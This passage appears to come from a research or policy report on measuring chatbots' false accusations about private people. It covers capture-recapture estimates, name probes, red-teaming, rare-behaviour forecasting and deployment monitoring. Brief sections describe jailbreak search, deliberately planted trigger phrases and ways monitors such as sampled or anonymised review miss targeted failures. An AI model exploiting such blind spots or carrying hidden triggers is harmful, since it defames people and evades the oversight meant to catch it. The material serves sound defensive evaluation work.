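Another remedy is to estimate each group separately and add the results. *Using Multiple Methods to Estimate Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV)‐associated Hospitalization Rates* describes a hospital in Ohio where children did not have equal chances of entering two monitoring systems, so the analysis had to account for this. But splitting the data requires enough matches in each group. In the example with 100 well-known people, the other 400 would produce only half a match on average. Youkee and colleagues also had too few cases to split.

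Model updates instead push the estimate up. Suppose 500 people are affected before an update and 500 afterwards, but only 250 people are in both groups. If self-queries find 8% of the first group and the probe finds 10% of the second, the counts are again 40 and 50, but the expected overlap is two people. The simple estimate would be 1,000, although no more than 500 people were affected at any one time. Even a short gap between the two searches can matter. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, notes that children who moved in or out during two days of counting would have inflated its estimates. A monitor should run both searches on the same version of the model, with the same web-search setting.

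Blocking is easier to deal with, because the company knows which names it has blocked. It can run the probe on a version without the blocks, or run it before acting on less urgent reports. The company shouldn't delay its response to a serious accusation for the sake of the probe, so the monitor may have to count some of the people with blocked names separately.

Two sources do not provide enough information to test whether they are independent, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. For chatbot errors, the third could be reports from employers, journalists and other people who were not asking about themselves. With three sources, a statistical model can allow for links between pairs, as in *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses*, a study of children in France.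 That model still had to assume that no further link involved all three sources.

Adding more sources will not bring people into the estimate if none of the sources can find them. If every search uses only the question "Who is this?", the estimated total will leave out errors like the embezzlement claim about Walters, which came up in an answer about a lawsuit.

### What to publish

A monitor should publish the number of people found by each search, the overlap, the dates, the model version and an interval, so that others can repeat the calculation. It should also state which population and which kind of error the figures cover, and how staff matched the names, though the names can stay private. If several people were able to report the same error, the monitor should add how many people had one report, two reports and so on.

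The usual interval covers only chance variation, so a second estimate under a less favourable assumption is worth including. For the worked example, the published result could read:

> From 1 March to 31 May, self-queries to version 4.1 of the model uncovered false accusations against 40 adult residents, all confirmed. A name probe of the same version and population found 50, four of whom were also in the first group. We estimate that 417 residents were affected (95% interval 119 to 715). If we missed half of the true matches between the two groups, the estimate would be 231. These figures exclude accusations that appear only in answers to questions about something else.

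If no one appears in both searches, the monitor should publish a lower limit instead of an estimate. For example, if two independent searches find 40 and 50 people with no overlap, reasoning similar to the rule of three puts the total above about 700 with 95% confidence. If self-reports are the only source, the monitor can publish the number of people confirmed as affected, but has no basis for estimating a total.

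## Self-queries compared with red-teaming and systematic name testing

A name probe can supply the second count for a capture–recapture estimate, and it also finds errors, as do red-teaming and a developer's monitoring of its model's real answers. These methods and self-queries differ mostly in which names they cover and whether anyone involved can recognise a false claim.

| Method | Names it reaches | Who can tell that a claim is false | Whose question it tests | Main cost | What it misses |
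|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-queries | People who think of asking | The person concerned | The subject's own | Persuading many people to ask and report | People who never ask, and errors that only strangers see |
| Red-teaming | Names that testers choose or the model volunteers | Nobody, until someone investigates | A specialist's | Experts' time and computing | Private people whom no tester thinks of |
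| Name probe | Everyone on a chosen list | Nobody, until someone investigates | A standard one | Checking the accusations | Errors that the standard questions don't elicit |
| Provider monitoring | Anyone whom users ask about | Nobody, until someone investigates | A real stranger's | Loss of privacy, and review of flagged answers | Questions that nobody has asked yet, and excluded conversations |

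### What current tests of facts about people measure

OpenAI's PersonQA tests AI models on facts about people. The software developer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, quotes the company's description of it as an evaluation that "aims to elicit hallucinations". OpenAI built it from publicly available facts, so it can hardly cover people with no public record.

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered 59% of the PersonQA questions correctly and hallucinated on 33%, while the older o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. If these are shares of all the questions, o1 left about 37% unanswered and o3 left 8%, so o3 got more right partly because it attempted more. Willison (2025), who reproduced the figures, could find no further details of the test, so outsiders can't tell how obscure the people in the questions are.

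More recent system cards don't offer an obvious successor. In the hallucination sections of the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards, OpenAI reports only the test on conversations that users had flagged, with no separate result for claims about people. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

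A single accuracy figure would be a poor guide to how often a model makes false claims. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, with 24% of its answers correct against 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly and declined 1%, while the newer model answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%. When a question is about a private person, declining is usually the right response, so a useful test would count false claims rather than correct ones.

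The developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, tested how a model responds to questions about private people. *Apertus* (2025) describes the risk that a user asks about a private person, gets a false answer, assumes that the model has inside knowledge and acts on the answer. The model consistently refused to answer in every language the testers tried, but it refused less reliably when the name was similar to that of a notable public figure. This fits the earlier suggestion that a half-familiar name can make a model less likely to decline.

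The Apertus team judged the risk sufficiently mitigated because nobody could have thought the answers were about a real person in that context. That may be true of the names in the test, but many real people have names that resemble a celebrity's. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists "Private Person Defamation" among the risks that testers checked by hand before the next version's release. Tests like these can show how a model treats a kind of question, but a handful of names can't reveal an error about one person in 10,000.

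### Red-teaming

Red-teamers can try questions that ordinary people would never ask a chatbot. To look for targeted failures, they can leave out the name and let the model supply it. A single prompt from Volokh, asking for five law professors who had harassed someone, produced at least three false stories. A tester could ask the same about dentists in Trondheim or court reporters in Oslo, then check each name that comes back. This method reaches people no tester would have thought of, but it misses errors like the one about Holmen if they appear only when somebody types the name.

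Specialists are also the best people to look for a deliberately planted failure, because it may appear only after an unusual phrase that the person the claim is about is very unlikely to type by chance.

Automated red-teaming takes a lot of computing power. To search GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, a common AI chip. Using similar computing power to search for errors about private people would probably achieve much less, because automated attacks need a way to check whether each attempt worked. Software can often detect an answer that helps a criminal, but it can't determine from the text alone that a plausible biography is false.

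Red-teaming can produce false positives, because a persistent tester can get many models to say something damaging about almost anyone, for example by asking for a crime story. A red-team finding should therefore count as a targeted failure only if a question that a real user might ask also produces it.

### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

Developers can also try to predict failures that their tests were too small to show. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this using each test question's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the question produces a given bad answer. This probability can be higher for some questions than others even if none of them produced the bad answer in the test. The pattern among the highest probabilities gives a rough estimate of how likely the worst question in a much larger set would be to produce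 it.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each question in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. The score rises with $p$ and makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test questions that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, $\ln(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$.
4. Among $n$ questions, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share of $1/n$ reaches. Setting $a\psi + b = -\ln n$ gives $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$, which converts back to a probability.

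Because the line is straight, $-\ln p$ shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million for the worst question in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Reducing it by another third gives 6.1, so the worst question in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%. Repeating the step gives about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

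The main experiments concerned misuse. A language model wrote questions intended to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues then tried to forecast, from a small sample of questions, how effective the most effective question in a large set would be. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

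Across all the sizes they tried, with tests of 100 to 1,000 questions, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted one curve to all the test questions underestimated it 72% of the time, which is worse for safety because a low forecast is falsely reassuring.

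Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific text, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a name probe would have to do, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. They also used the forecasts to decide which of two models should generate red-team questions on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

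The method assumes that the test questions and the questions people later ask come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. This seriously limits its use for targeted failures. A developer that tests the names of athletes and academics can forecast the worst answer about a larger group of athletes and academics, but not about a retired farmer whose name appears once in a local court report, because the test included nobody comparable.

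Even a random sample of names may not be enough. If one person in 10,000 is affected, there is a 91% chance that 900 random names include none of them. The ten highest scores would then reflect only how readily the model invents crimes about people for whom it has no specific error. If the model repeats a murder story in 20% of its answers about one man, his score would be far above the others, and the trend among those names need not predict it. The forecast could work if elicitation probabilities rise gradually from one name to the next, but nobody has tested this. At best, it would predict that some name in 90,000 has a high probability, without identifying the name.

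### How to run a name probe

A name probe avoids some of this guesswork by asking about far more names. The basic procedure is as follows.

1. Draw names at random from a list that covers the population, such as a register of residents. Keep a separate sample from groups at higher risk, such as court reporters or people who share a name with an offender.
2. Write the questions before seeing any answers, and use the same ones for every name. Include the name alone and the name with a town or occupation.
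3. Add invented names, to reveal claims that the model makes about almost anybody, and a few names with a confirmed error, to test whether the probe would notice it.
4. Ask the questions and keep records as for a self-query, with a new conversation each time.
5. Use a model to flag serious claims. Have people read all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest, because the model will miss some.
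6. Investigate the flagged claims, and count the ones that remain undecided separately.

Suppose, as in the self-query example, that the model makes a false accusation about one person in 10,000 and the elicitation probability is 0.2. An organiser asks about 10,000 random names 20 times each. If a name belongs to an affected person, the chance of seeing the error at least once is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or about 0.988. For the whole probe, the chance of eliciting at least one error is

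$$1 - (1 - 0.0001 \times 0.988)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

The corresponding calculation for self-queries in a population of one million gave about a 5% chance of a confirmed report, whereas the 63% is only the chance that an error appears in an answer. On the same self-query figures, the chance that at least one affected person sees the error is also about 63%. It falls to 5% because only 10% of those people report the error and a checker confirms only half of the reports.

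The probe doesn't depend on users reporting errors, but its organiser still has to establish which accusations are false, and the 63% figure doesn't account for this work. Some of the strangers in the 200,000 answers will have real convictions, which a model with web search may describe correctly. If it does so for 1% of the names, the organiser has to investigate about 100 true accusations to find, on average, one false one.

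For the same number of answers, asking once about each of 200,000 names raises the chance of eliciting an error from 63% to 98%. It would find four false accusations on average instead of one, but also about 2,000 true ones, so each error found would take about 500 investigations instead of 100. When checking an accusation costs more than asking about a name, as it usually will, asking about fewer names more often can be the better choice. Repetition also suits a fixed list, such as the members of a trade union, because asking 20 times about each person finds 99% of the affected members, compared with 20% when asking once.

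Some investigations will fail regardless of budget, because the records are closed or because the question contained only a common name and nobody can tell which person the answer is about.

Automated checking can make errors about individuals harder to detect. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) checks claims using a model with web search, which is prompted to mark a claim as true if it "can not be verified". This rule is reasonable for a study meant to collect only definite falsehoods, but in a name probe it would pass an invented conviction because the web contains nothing about it.

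The choice of marking model also matters. When Monperrus had models mark his biographies, GPT-4o mini found only 34% of the known false claims, and about three-quarters of the matches it reported were wrong. The names with confirmed errors in step 3 are therefore worth including.

An organiser can reduce the work by testing whether each accusation has a source, instead of whether it is false. If a model generates a claim that a private person committed fraud and can't cite a page that supports it, the developer has a problem to fix even if the claim is true. The organiser should report an unsourced accusation as unsupported unless someone confirms that it is false. A sourced accusation still needs checking, because the page may be wrong or concern a namesake.

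### Monitoring real answers

A developer that monitors its own service sees the questions that strangers ask about a person. For instance, the embezzlement claim about Walters would have been in OpenAI's records, even though the question that produced it was unlikely to come from Walters or a name probe.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI has used real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers remove the final answer from a conversation and have the new model write a replacement, which a grading model checks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compare the forecast rates with the real ones. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

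The forecasts were informative overall, but one of the largest errors concerned fabricated facts, the category most relevant here. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 127 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual figure was 322. The previous model's rate was 268, so the simulation predicted a fall when the rate rose. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that the grader for this category has relatively low precision, meaning that more of its flags are wrong. False claims about private people are probably a small part of the category, which covers any fabricated fact.

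The data also leave out much that would matter for targeted failures. OpenAI used conversations only from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, and automatically removed identifying information. It excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise and products that use the API, any of which an employer might well use to check a job applicant.

Even with the names left in, a sample of this size would be too small. The GPT-5.4 study sampled about 700,000 answers, which was enough to rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that appeared in more than about 0.003% of answers. If one answer in 1,000 is about a private person, a false accusation with the prevalence and elicitation probability used above would appear in one answer in 50 million, a rate about 1,400 times lower than that limit. But Jones and colleagues note that deployed models process billions of queries a day, and on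 these assumptions a billion answers would contain 20 false accusations. To catch them, the developer would have to screen every answer, not just a sample.

Outside researchers can run the same kind of simulation on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts of misbehaviour based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to estimate roughly how often common problems occur, but WildChat is anonymised, so it is little use for finding errors about particular people.

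#### Names that models fail to recognise

Screening every answer for accusations against people requires software that can recognise people's names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place, company or mineral. It put each name into short passages that could be about either a person or a thing. One passage mentions finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site, and popular models classified Adomite, a real surname, as a substance.

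The models found 20% to 40% fewer of these names than of common American first names. GPT-5 recognised 97% of the common names, 72% of the ambiguous ones and only 12% of those that resembled minerals. The passages were deliberately confusing, and people who took a similar test recognised only about two-thirds of the ambiguous names. A question such as "Who is this?" makes it much clearer that the name belongs to a person, so a filter for accusations would probably miss fewer names. It would still mainly miss people with unusual names, and it could miss some of them every time.

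A monitoring system can also discard targeted failures by design. Pham and colleagues describe Clio, which Anthropic uses to study how people use its Claude models without reading their conversations. Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation without names, groups similar summaries and drops any group below a minimum size. These steps protect users' privacy, but they also discard the name needed to investigate a false claim and hide any problem that came up in only a few conversations.

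#### Weighing the view against privacy

To investigate every accusation a chatbot makes, a developer would have to keep the name of the accused person, the alleged crime and perhaps the identity of the user who asked. Most of the people named would be private individuals, and a leak of these records could do more damage than the chatbot's original answers.

A filter that acts as the model answers is easier to justify than a searchable archive. OpenAI says that it already scans certain conversations and blocks some unsafe outputs in real time. A similar filter could block any serious, unsourced accusation against a named person and record only how often it did so. It would work without checking whether the accusation was true, and it would protect people who never ask about themselves. However, it would sometimes block true statements, and the person accused would never learn that the model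 had been making the claim. For private individuals, that still seems better than a searchable archive.

### A combined programme

The hardest part of a name probe is telling whether a claim is false, which the person concerned can do most easily. An organiser can therefore ask people for permission, put the questions to the model on their behalf and send them any serious claims to check. With 10,000 participants, 20 answers about each and the same prevalence and elicitation probability, the chance of eliciting at least one error is again 63%. If 80% of participants reply and a checker can confirm what they say, the chance of at least one confirmed error is about 55%. Because the participants are volunteers, this method is better for finding errors than for estimating how common they are.

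A developer could run this kind of probe before each major release, adding the names from earlier confirmed reports if those people agree. Red-teamers could focus on what the probe can't cover, such as planted triggers and questions that leave out the name. After release, a real-time filter would limit the harm from errors that both methods missed. An outside body should also run its own probe through the public chatbot, since a developer may test the model without the search tools and filters that users get.

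Ordinary self-queries would then mainly find kinds of error that nobody had thought to look for. For example, a probe or filter for crimes would have missed ChatGPT's claim that Alexander Hanff was dead, but Hanff could see at once that it was false. After confirming a report like his, the developer can add false deaths to the next probe and the filter to check for the same error about people who have never asked about themselves.
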